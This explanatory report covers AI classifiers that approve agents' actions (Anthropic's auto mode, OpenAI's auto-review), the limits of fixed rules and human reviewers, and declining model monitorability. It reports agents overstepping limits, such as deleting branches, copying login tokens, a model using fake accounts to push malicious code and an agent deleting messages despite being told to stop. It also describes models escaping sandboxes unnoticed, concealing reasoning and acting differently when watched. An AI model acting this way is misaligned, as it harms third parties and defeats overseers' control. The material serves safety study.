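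The developers of the most resistant guardrail had trained it to write a short analysis and a verdict, usually about 170 tokens per check. Planted text alone did not make it write at length. The researchers got an 18-fold increase only by also forcing the model to continue past its normal stopping point, which an attacker who can only edit a web page usually could not do. But a guardrail with so little room to reason may miss attacks that can be recognized only in context, which is why developers adopted the slower kind.

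## AI systems that oversee other AI systems

The guardrails in the overload experiments were AI models that checked the actions of AI agents. Companies use this arrangement because agents can take far more actions than people could review.

In a typical pipeline, an agent proposes an action, such as running a command. A second model, the overseer, reads a record of the session and allows the action, blocks it or flags it for a person, who may also see a sample of the unflagged cases. The record may include the user's request, the files and web pages the agent opened, its actions and its written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that overseers typically review both actions and reasoning.

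Outsiders write some of this record, as they do in a SOC, but the agent under review writes much of the rest and can mislead the overseer without being dishonest. If an agent wrongly concludes that a live database is a test copy, it will state this in its reasoning, and an overseer that believes the reasoning will make the same mistake.

### Why Anthropic moved approval to a classifier

Claude Code originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests and paid less attention over time. They could avoid the requests by using a sandbox, which needed new settings for each new capability, or by turning off permission checks. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced a third option, in which a classifier decides instead of the user.

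Anthropic was mainly worried about agents that exceed their instructions. Inside the company, agents had deleted shared code branches after misreading a request, copied an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster and tried to alter a production database. Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch this "overeager" behaviour and honest mistakes. It also expected the classifier to block actions caused by prompt injection or by a model pursuing its own goals, though it said it was not currently seeing models do the latter in practice.

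### How auto mode decides

Auto mode combines fixed rules with a model:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later.
2. For most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives a one-word answer. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
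3. If the answer is to block, the model considers the action again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If it still decides to block, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the user takes over.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where prompt injections usually arrive. If text on a web page causes the agent to upload passwords, the classifier sees only an upload that the user never requested. Removing these contents also keeps out the kind of planted text that overloaded other guardrails.

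Without the agent's explanations and the file contents, the classifier can't tell whether an agent that cancels job "abc123" looked up that name or invented it. Even so, the classifier did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic gave it this text.

A separate detector reads files and web pages before the agent receives them. It can only add a warning, so fooling it leaves the agent no worse protected than it would be without the detector.

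When an agent delegates work to another agent, the first agent's own words can still reach the classifier. The second agent receives its instructions as if they came from a user, so everything it does may look authorised. Anthropic deals with this by having the classifier check the delegation, then review the second agent's actions before its results go back to the first.

### Auto mode's error rates

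Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test | Error after the quick check | Error after both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions allowed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks allowed, from 1,000 artificial attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step's only effect is to release actions that the quick check would have blocked, much as a triage model closes alerts. It removes about 95% of the false alarms but also releases about 11% of the overeager actions that the quick check caught.

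The true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%, because the estimate is based on only 52 real cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't necessarily give permission to overwrite its history.

A blocked agent can also try another approach. If each attempt has a 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 43% of the time. That chance would be lower if the attempts tend to fail together.

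Auto mode did much worse in an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous situations in software operations. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Many were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. Anthropic's figures describe the classifier, so they don't cover harm an agent can do through actions the fixed rules allow.

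### Auto mode compared with manual approval

Auto mode removes a human reviewer for users who read every request carefully, so an attacker has to fool only models. Anthropic acknowledges that it is "arguably a regression" for these users, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. For users who had turned off all permission checks, auto mode adds a stage that can only block actions.

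In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans, arguing that few users were careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

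Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have stopped 943 of the study's commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. Auto mode allowed 116 commands, and the testers rejected only six of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. The testers added little because they tended to miss the same commands as auto mode.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer whose company's data was at risk. The commands also weren't designed to fool the classifier.

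Anthropic's data from real use is harder to interpret, because users chose between manual approval and auto mode themselves and a model graded the harm. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

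Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks designed to find its weaknesses. After Anthropic gave auto mode's classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks in the second test, so the improvement doesn't just reflect fixes for known attacks.

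### OpenAI's auto-review

OpenAI added a similar feature to Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same reasons as Anthropic. Frequent approval requests led users to approve commands they didn't understand, write overly broad exceptions or turn off the restrictions.

Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network. When an action would exceed those limits, a second agent decides whether to allow it, instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that adding this reviewer leaves the limits unchanged. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven and asked the user about the other three.

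| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the model doesn't check | Read-only actions and edits inside the project | Everything inside the sandbox |
| Reviewing model at launch | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Acceptable actions blocked | 0.4% of real actions | 0.9% of real requests to leave the sandbox |
| Overeager actions allowed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |

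The companies used different test cases, so the table doesn't show which reviewer is more accurate. Auto-review also caught 99.3% of artificial prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. Its score fell to 90.2% when the test included deletion and tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional misses less serious.

Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of attempts succeeded without a reviewer and 5.8% succeeded with auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. Because the models resisted nearly all of these attacks on their own, the Claude result is little evidence of how well auto mode's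 classifier works.

Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to either reviewer. By contrast, the Friendly Fire attack got a malicious program past the automatic approval in both products.

Trębacz and colleagues say their own testers also misled auto-review, and that OpenAI doesn't expect such a system to provide guarantees. It is not meant to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims, because that model might make a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where auto-review doesn't check its actions. Compared with traditional security controls, they write, auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", meaning that it can take a user's intentions into account, but its decisions are less predictable than a fixed rule's.

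### When the overseer has the same blind spots

Both companies launched their reviewers with models from the same family as the agents under review. The earlier comparisons found that language models often make the same mistakes, in some tests especially when they come from the same developer.

An overseer's average miss rate may understate how often it will miss an agent's dangerous actions. A well-trained agent avoids most actions it recognises as dangerous, so the dangerous ones it does attempt tend to be those it considers acceptable. An overseer with similar training may consider them acceptable too. This could help explain why auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions but only 5.7% of artificial data leaks, although the leaks may have been easier to recognise.

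Neither company reports testing a reviewer from another developer. Such a reviewer might not help if it were less capable, because Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risks and users' intentions.

### Newer models are harder to monitor

Auto mode's classifier ignores the agent's reasoning, which protects it from persuasive excuses. But a harmful plan may consist of steps that look harmless individually, and the plan may appear only in the agent's reasoning. Anthropic therefore regards monitoring reasoning as a complement to auto mode.

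UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al.) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI oversight was likely to change. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) had found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected.

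The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main results:

- GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing down any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best model managed problems that would take about six minutes.
- Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
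- When told to escape from the weakest simulated sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 did so without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused to attempt the escape in 64% of runs and escaped unnoticed in about 16%. The monitor, which read only the model's actions, caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Researchers asked for this behaviour, so these tests show what models can do but not how often they would do it unprompted.

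OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down closely follows improvements in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. If that continues, developers may make models harder to monitor just by improving them.

Models may also behave differently when they think someone is watching. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. Results from testing an AI overseer may therefore not apply to its ordinary use.

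According to 凤凰网科技, UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its safeguards, including monitoring, would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known forms of misalignment. In a review for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

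Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. If the reviewers are right, the case for low risk will weaken as models become more capable. UK AISI's results suggest that monitoring may become less reliable at the same time.

### Removing internet access

In July 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people or organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to accept malicious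 code. UK AISI says no harm resulted.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this reflects better training or awareness of being tested. Without internet access, Mythos 5 could not have contacted the developer, whatever its training or beliefs. More information might not have stopped it. When UK AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often.

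UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. It then tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

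A limit on an AI system works only if someone sets it up correctly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

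### What fixed limits leave undecided

Removing internet access also prevents legitimate work. UK AISI had allowed internet access so that the model would have the same tools as a real attacker, and many coding tasks require downloading software. Once an agent has access, a person or another system has to judge how the agent uses it.

Fixed rules can only partly determine whether an upload is safe. Uploading code to a team's private repository is routine, but uploading it to a public one could be a serious leak. Software can check whether a repository is public, but it can't always determine whether the code is confidential. Anthropic now gives auto mode's classifier the repository's visibility and leaves it to judge whether the code is confidential.

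Anthropic has also added "hard denies", which stop auto mode from approving a data leak even if the user asks for it. The classifier no longer has to decide whether the user agreed to the leak, the question it most often got wrong. But it still has to identify the action as a leak, so a hard deny is less certain to prevent one than a sandbox with no network connection.

There are too many of these judgments for people to make them all. After the four incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million session records for similar cases. It first scanned the records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. At one minute per record, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the 9.2 million and about 4,000 years to read all 481 million.

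The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing similar or worse. But an earlier AI search had missed a set of records that included one of the four, and Anthropic found the records only while gathering material for METR. Claude was also reviewing the behaviour of other Claude models, so it may have shared their blind spots.

People could check a random sample of the records that Claude cleared. Reading 3,000 of them would take 50 hours at the same pace. If they found no incidents, they could be 95% confident that Claude had missed incidents in fewer than about 0.1% of the records it cleared. In 9.2 million records, that could still mean up to 9,200 missed incidents.

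## How fixed rules and human reviewers fail

An organisation that removes AI from its pipeline has to rely on fixed rules and human reviewers. Attackers exploited both long before language models existed, and a rule can do great damage even when nobody attacks it.

### Traffic that a detector and its target read differently

In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) tested four of the most popular network intrusion detectors of the time. These products searched copies of network traffic for patterns found in known attacks. Computers send data in small packets, so a detector has to piece the packets together and predict how the receiving computer will interpret them.

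An attacker can evade a rule that looks for the word "attack" by sending one letter per packet and adding a packet that contains an X and a deliberate error, which makes the target discard it. A detector that doesn't check for the error reads "attXack" and raises no alert, while the target reads "attack". The attacker can also do the reverse and send a packet that the detector ignores but the target accepts.

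All four products recognised the test attack when it arrived normally, but Ptacek and Newsham found ways to evade each of them. None recognised the attack once the sender had split its packets into fragments. Ptacek and Newsham could run only some of the tests on one product, and another was a monitoring toolkit rather than a finished detector.

Evading a detector leaves a network no worse off than having no detector, but some products could also block addresses, which created a new attack. Because senders can forge the source address on many kinds of packet, an attacker could fake an attack from the DNS servers a company uses, and the detector would cut the company off from them. Ptacek and Newsham advised operators not to respond automatically to attacks that are easy to forge. They also suggested a list of addresses that the detector must never block, which none of the products appeared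 to offer.

### Antivirus software that let attackers in

Malware authors often compress their programs to disguise them, so antivirus software unpacks files before scanning them. Ormandy (2016), a security researcher at Google's Project Zero, found that Symantec's scanning engine did some of this unpacking in the Windows kernel, the most privileged part of the system. The engine set aside memory according to one size stated in the file, but copied in data according to another. If the second size was larger, the extra data overwrote neighbouring memory, which can let an attacker take control of the computer.

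The engine scanned incoming files automatically, so an attacker only had to email one, and the recipient didn't have to open it. Another flaw was in PowerPoint-reading code that ran only at the most aggressive scanning level. The default setting switched to that level for certain unusual files, so Ormandy made his test file look more suspicious by adding an unusual component, which caused the flawed code to run.

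Hackett (2016) reports in *Google Found Disastrous Symantec and Norton Vulnerabilities* that the flaws affected 17 business products and eight products for consumers and small firms. An unopened attachment would have done nothing without the antivirus software, so the software made this attack possible. Ormandy calls antivirus "a significant tradeoff in terms of increasing attack surface".

### A rule file that crashed millions of computers

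The outage of 19 July 2024 began with an update to Falcon, a security product that runs on customers' computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the faulty file contained detection rules and was separate from Falcon's AI models. The failure developed in four steps:

1. In February, CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the code that applied the rules supplied only 20 values.
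2. The tests and the first rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never tried to read it.
3. In July, a new rule required a particular value there. The validation software approved the rule because it also assumed that there would be 21 values.
4. Falcon tried to read the missing value, and Windows crashed.

Releasing the file in stages could have revealed the problem on a few computers first, but CrowdStrike had not done this. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Ten days later, about 99% of Falcon installations on Windows were back online.

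This failure closely resembles Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, when the file for its bot model grew too large. In both cases, a company quickly distributed data that its software could not handle, and it made little difference whether the data served a rule or a model.

Engineers can often repair such faults completely. CrowdStrike says this one cannot happen again, whereas nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. But AI stages also need ordinary software to open files and install updates, so replacing a rule with a model can add the model's weaknesses without removing the old ones.

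### Alert fatigue

Analysts who face too many alerts take shortcuts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, reports that they skim by severity, rely too much on their tools' severity scores and write rules that suppress whole categories of alert. If an attack raises only alerts in a suppressed category, 100% of its alerts are suppressed, a higher rate than for any manipulated triage model described so far.

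*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) cites a 2022 study of SOC analysts, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, that has "99% false positives" in its title. The study was qualitative, so the figure is not a measured average. At that rate, though, an analyst who closed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time while missing every attack, so the incentive to read carefully can be weak.

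*CORTEX* (2025), which proposes an AI triage system, cites the breach of the US retailer Target as an example. Target's security tools had raised alerts, but these were lost among all the others.

### Accepting a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output despite evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes following incorrect advice from missing a problem that the machine did not flag. In a security operations center, missing an unflagged problem lets an attack through. Security practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance as a bigger concern than language models inventing facts.

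The size of the effect varies widely between studies:

- *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave people incorrect AI advice on easy identification tasks. It estimates that 18.2% of the general public and 8.3% of cadets at the US military academy followed the advice.
- *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had medical experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice overturned a correct judgment. Time pressure did not make this more common, but the resulting errors were larger.
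- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort.

The 7% figure understates the risk when the AI is wrong, because the 560 assessments include cases in which its advice was right.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. The evidence for this bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, which suggests that some participants in the other studies had little reason to check the AI's answers.

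AI can strongly affect security analysts even when they are doing their usual work. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a Microsoft trial of its own agent for sorting emails that employees had reported as suspicious. The 167 professional analysts were randomly assigned to three groups and paid partly for speed and accuracy. One group worked without AI, another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and a third received emails in the agent's order without knowing that AI was involved.

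Each analyst judged 25 real emails. Because the agent had made no mistakes on the original set, Bono made some of its verdicts wrong and attached plausible reasons. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. When it wrongly flagged a harmless email, the two groups made about the same number of mistakes.

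The analysts had some reason to trust the agent, because the researchers had told them that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Relying on those verdicts makes sense for ordinary email, but an attacker who can manipulate the agent chooses which emails it gets wrong, so the 95% figure doesn't apply to the attacker's emails.

### Approving without reading

Permission requests depend on a person noticing the rare dangerous one. In the Anthropic study described earlier, professional testers rejected 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic also found that this rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while its automatic classifier did as well late in a session as early on.

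Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably rejected some safe plans because they didn't like them.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who don't work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond what the user had requested, including reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

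| How the system made decisions | Excessive actions blocked | Excessive actions approved when the person was asked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved or refused every action | 60% | 40% |
| An AI reviewer allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 54% | 46% |
| The person set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 40% | 67% |

The AI reviewer referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, so every one that went ahead had a person's approval. Setting rules in advance did not help much because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of what the assistant asked to do.

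These rates probably overstate how often people would approve something harmful. Participants had nothing of their own at risk, and some of the actions were fairly innocent, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also assigned some later participants directly to the group that set rules, so assignment was not fully random.

Even a careful reviewer may lack the information to decide whether to approve a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the approval request showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Automatic approval contributed to the problems in 80 reports, including some of those 31.

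Attackers can also make a malicious request appear to fit the task. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) were more willing to approve an action that matched what they had asked the agent to do. The Friendly Fire attack used such a match by disguising a malicious program as part of a security check.

### Deceiving and persuading a reviewer

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer. The employee was suspicious at first, but joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the financial officer and other colleagues. According to Hong Kong police, the others on the call were deepfakes. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million).

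This fraud did not depend on an AI stage in Arup's payment process. The employee tried to check the request, but the fraudsters also controlled the video call that seemed to confirm it. Calling the financial officer on a number Arup already had would have been an independent check.

AI can also persuade people by argument. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

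In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for talking to a professional fundraiser.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When limited to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

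Hackenburg and colleagues did not test security reviewers, who may have evidence that contradicts the AI. The persuasive effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that matters little if a reviewer needs to be persuaded only long enough to approve a payment. Limiting the length of an agent's explanation could help. Anthropic's auto mode, which moved approval from users to a classifier, goes further by withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier.

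### What makes a human check independent

A person who sees only an AI summary can judge whether it makes sense, but not whether it leaves out an attack. If an AI system misses 20% of malicious emails and analysts miss 17% of those, as they did without AI in Bono's trial, 3.4% of attacks get past both. If the analysts miss 46%, as they did after seeing the agent's wrong verdicts, 9.2% get through. The analysts in the trial could still open the original emails. If they had received only summaries that left out the attacks, the share getting through could have approached 20%.

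Raw evidence therefore matters, especially evidence the attacker cannot write. Analysts also know things that may not be in the log. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study in a working SOC, found that analysts combined formal procedures with their knowledge of the organisation's systems, users and recurring alerts. An analyst who knows that a colleague is on holiday may question a login that a model classifies as normal.

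Reviewers also benefit from seeing the evidence before the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on AI if they must decide for themselves first. Explanations can increase reliance on AI, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the whole task. A link to the exact log entry may therefore be more useful than a longer explanation.

The same principle can improve AI reviewers. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* found that a model reviewing its own work in the same session could introduce new errors. The researchers had the model state a conclusion, had a separate session review it, and required stronger evidence for closing an alert. Together, these changes cut the share of missed attacks from 40.4% to 3.1%. They still recommend human review for high-impact decisions, partly because an attacker may have influenced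 the evidence.

Reviewers need time to judge a case independently. Reading the original email and checking its links takes longer than agreeing with a summary, so a company that gives reviewers ten seconds per case is in effect telling them to agree.

Finally, the reviewer needs the power to refuse. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text in a prompt. Software that held each deletion until she approved it would have let her refuse.

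### How much AI helps defenders

Most available measurements come from companies that sell the products. In Bono's trial, analysts who reviewed only the emails the agent had flagged found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without AI. That result assumes a perfect agent. At 80% accuracy, which is closer to Microsoft's own measurements on larger samples, the gain was about fivefold. With 20% of emails malicious instead of 12%, it was about threefold.

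Roughly four-fifths of the improvement came from letting the agent close the emails it judged harmless. Bono recommends this because analysts usually agree with those verdicts. But analysts caught 54% of the malicious emails the agent had cleared, and closing cleared emails automatically would miss all of them.

The table uses the trial's rates to estimate the share of malicious emails caught. The second column applies the 68% suppression rate that Pandey and Bhujang measured for manipulated log labels, so it is an illustration, not a result for Microsoft's agent.

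| Process | Agent wrongly clears 20% | Agent wrongly clears 68% |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts read only flagged emails | 70% | 28% |
| Analysts read everything, with the agent's verdicts | 81% | 65% |
| Analysts read everything, without AI | 79% | 79% |
| Analysts have time to read half, without AI | 40% | 40% |

On an ordinary day, the agent greatly helps a team that can read only half its email, consistent with the earlier break-even formula. Under heavy manipulation, the same team would do better without it. Even analysts who read everything would catch fewer attacks with the agent's verdicts than without them. These estimates assume an email that fools the agent is no more likely than usual to fool the analyst.

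Other studies found substantial gains. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, ran a study with Dropzone AI, which sells AI for SOCs. More than 140 people took part, and those with AI investigated alerts 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), another Microsoft trial of its own product, administrators with AI were about 35% more accurate and took 30% less time. They managed devices and access, so the result is weaker evidence that AI helps people find attackers.

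Evidence from live operations is less conclusive about cause. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) found that the average time to resolve an incident fell by 30% at organisations that adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot. Organisations chose whether to adopt it, so other improvements made at the same time could explain part of the drop.

AI can also investigate by itself. The agent in *SIR-Bench* (2026) recognised 461 of 475 real attacks (97.1%) and correctly dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. The paper estimates from operational experience that human analysts under time pressure recognise 85% to 90% of attacks. The comparison is rough because the analysts did not judge the same cases.

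### Attacks that move faster than people

Some defenders argue that they need AI because attackers have it too. Suppose an intruder takes an hour to get from the first compromised computer to the customer database. If an alert waits 20 minutes and an analyst then investigates it in 30, the SOC has ten minutes left to stop the theft. If AI helps the intruder finish in 15 minutes, the theft is over before the analyst opens the alert. An AI assistant that cut the investigation time by 61% would reduce the total response time to about 32 minutes, which is still more than twice as long as the intruder needs.

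To stop such an attack, the pipeline has to act before a person decides, for example by disconnecting the compromised computer. A fixed rule can do this in seconds, so the need for speed is a reason to automate, but not necessarily to use AI. AI is useful if it recognises attacks that the rule would miss or avoids disconnecting computers unnecessarily. Whether a rule or AI makes the decision, an attacker may be able to trigger the response on purpose, as Ptacek and Newsham showed with forged addresses.

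Responding a few minutes faster also makes little difference when an intrusion goes unnoticed for months. *CORTEX* cites a 2025 IBM report that puts the time to identify and contain a breach at 241 days. Noticing such a breach earlier could save months.

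## Choosing which stages to keep as fixed rules or in human hands

An organisation can decide separately for each stage whether to use AI and how much authority to give it. The same model may be safe as an extra detector but dangerous if it has permission to change the company's DNS records. Six questions, based on the attacks and failures described so far, help tell such cases apart.

### Six questions about a stage

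1. Can an adversary write its input? Indirect routes count too, such as retraining data, retrieved documents and another model's summary. If no outsider can influence the input, the organisation only has to compare ordinary error rates, but that is rare in a security pipeline.
2. What authority does it hold? The answer depends on what the stage's account permits, whatever its prompt tells it to do. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a study of the rule files that coding agents read. Between 84% and 96% of the security rules in those files had no matching control in the software around the model, so only the model's obedience enforced them.
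3. Can its act be undone, and how fast? A customer whom the firewall wrongly blocked can come back an hour later, but nobody can recall an email that has already gone to an attacker.
4. Would anyone notice that it had been fooled? People complain about false alarms that affect them. A missed attack may leave no sign.
5. Does a later check rely on different evidence? A second model or a person who reads the same planted text may make the same mistake.
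6. What happens if it stops? It might crash, run out of time or refuse to answer, and an attacker may be able to cause any of these.

Being able to undo a mistake usually helps only if somebody notices it, but some actions end by themselves. If an agent can block an address for at most an hour, a wrongful block ends within that hour even if nobody notices. The organisation still has to limit how many addresses the agent can block and how often it can renew a block, or an attacker could use the agent to keep a thousand customers out all day.

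Analysts can look for missed attacks by reading a random sample of the alerts a model has closed, but this is slow. If a triage model closes 900 alerts a day and analysts read 20 of them, they have a 2.2% chance of seeing any particular attack that the model wrongly closed. An attacker could get 30 attacks closed before the analysts had an even chance of seeing one. Sampling can reveal that someone is routinely manipulating the model, but it is unlikely to stop an individual break-in.

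### Four possible roles for AI

| Answers | Role |
|---|---|
| The stage can raise alerts but can't close them or change anything | AI may only add alerts |
| Its mistakes end by themselves, or someone will notice and reverse them before they do serious harm | AI may decide |
| Its mistakes could do serious harm first, but an approver has independent evidence | AI may propose |
| Its mistakes could do serious harm first, and nobody can check them independently | No AI |

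A model that only adds alerts needs the fewest safeguards, as long as its alerts have their own reading time.

Having a person or rule approve an AI's proposed actions is safer than letting the AI decide alone, but only if the approver can catch bad proposals. An organisation that can't provide such an approver should use a fixed rule or have a person do the work from the start. It can still run a model alongside that rule or person to add alerts.

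Whatever role a model plays, any stage the pipeline can't do without for an hour needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the same model. Otherwise an attacker who can't fool the model may get the same result by disabling it.

### Collecting evidence with ordinary code

Cloudflare sells a service called Managed Defense, in which its analysts handle customers' security alerts. *Building an evidence-grounded agentic security operations harness on Cloudflare* (Cloudflare, 2026) describes specialised AI agents that help with this work. Deterministic code collects the evidence, models interpret it, and an analyst receives the result as a recommendation.

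In the online shop, such code could fetch the original request, the sender's other requests and the number of records the database returned for every SQL injection alert. The analyst would get this data directly, so a model could not leave any of it out or replace the sender's address, as the chatbot did in LevelBlue's demonstration.

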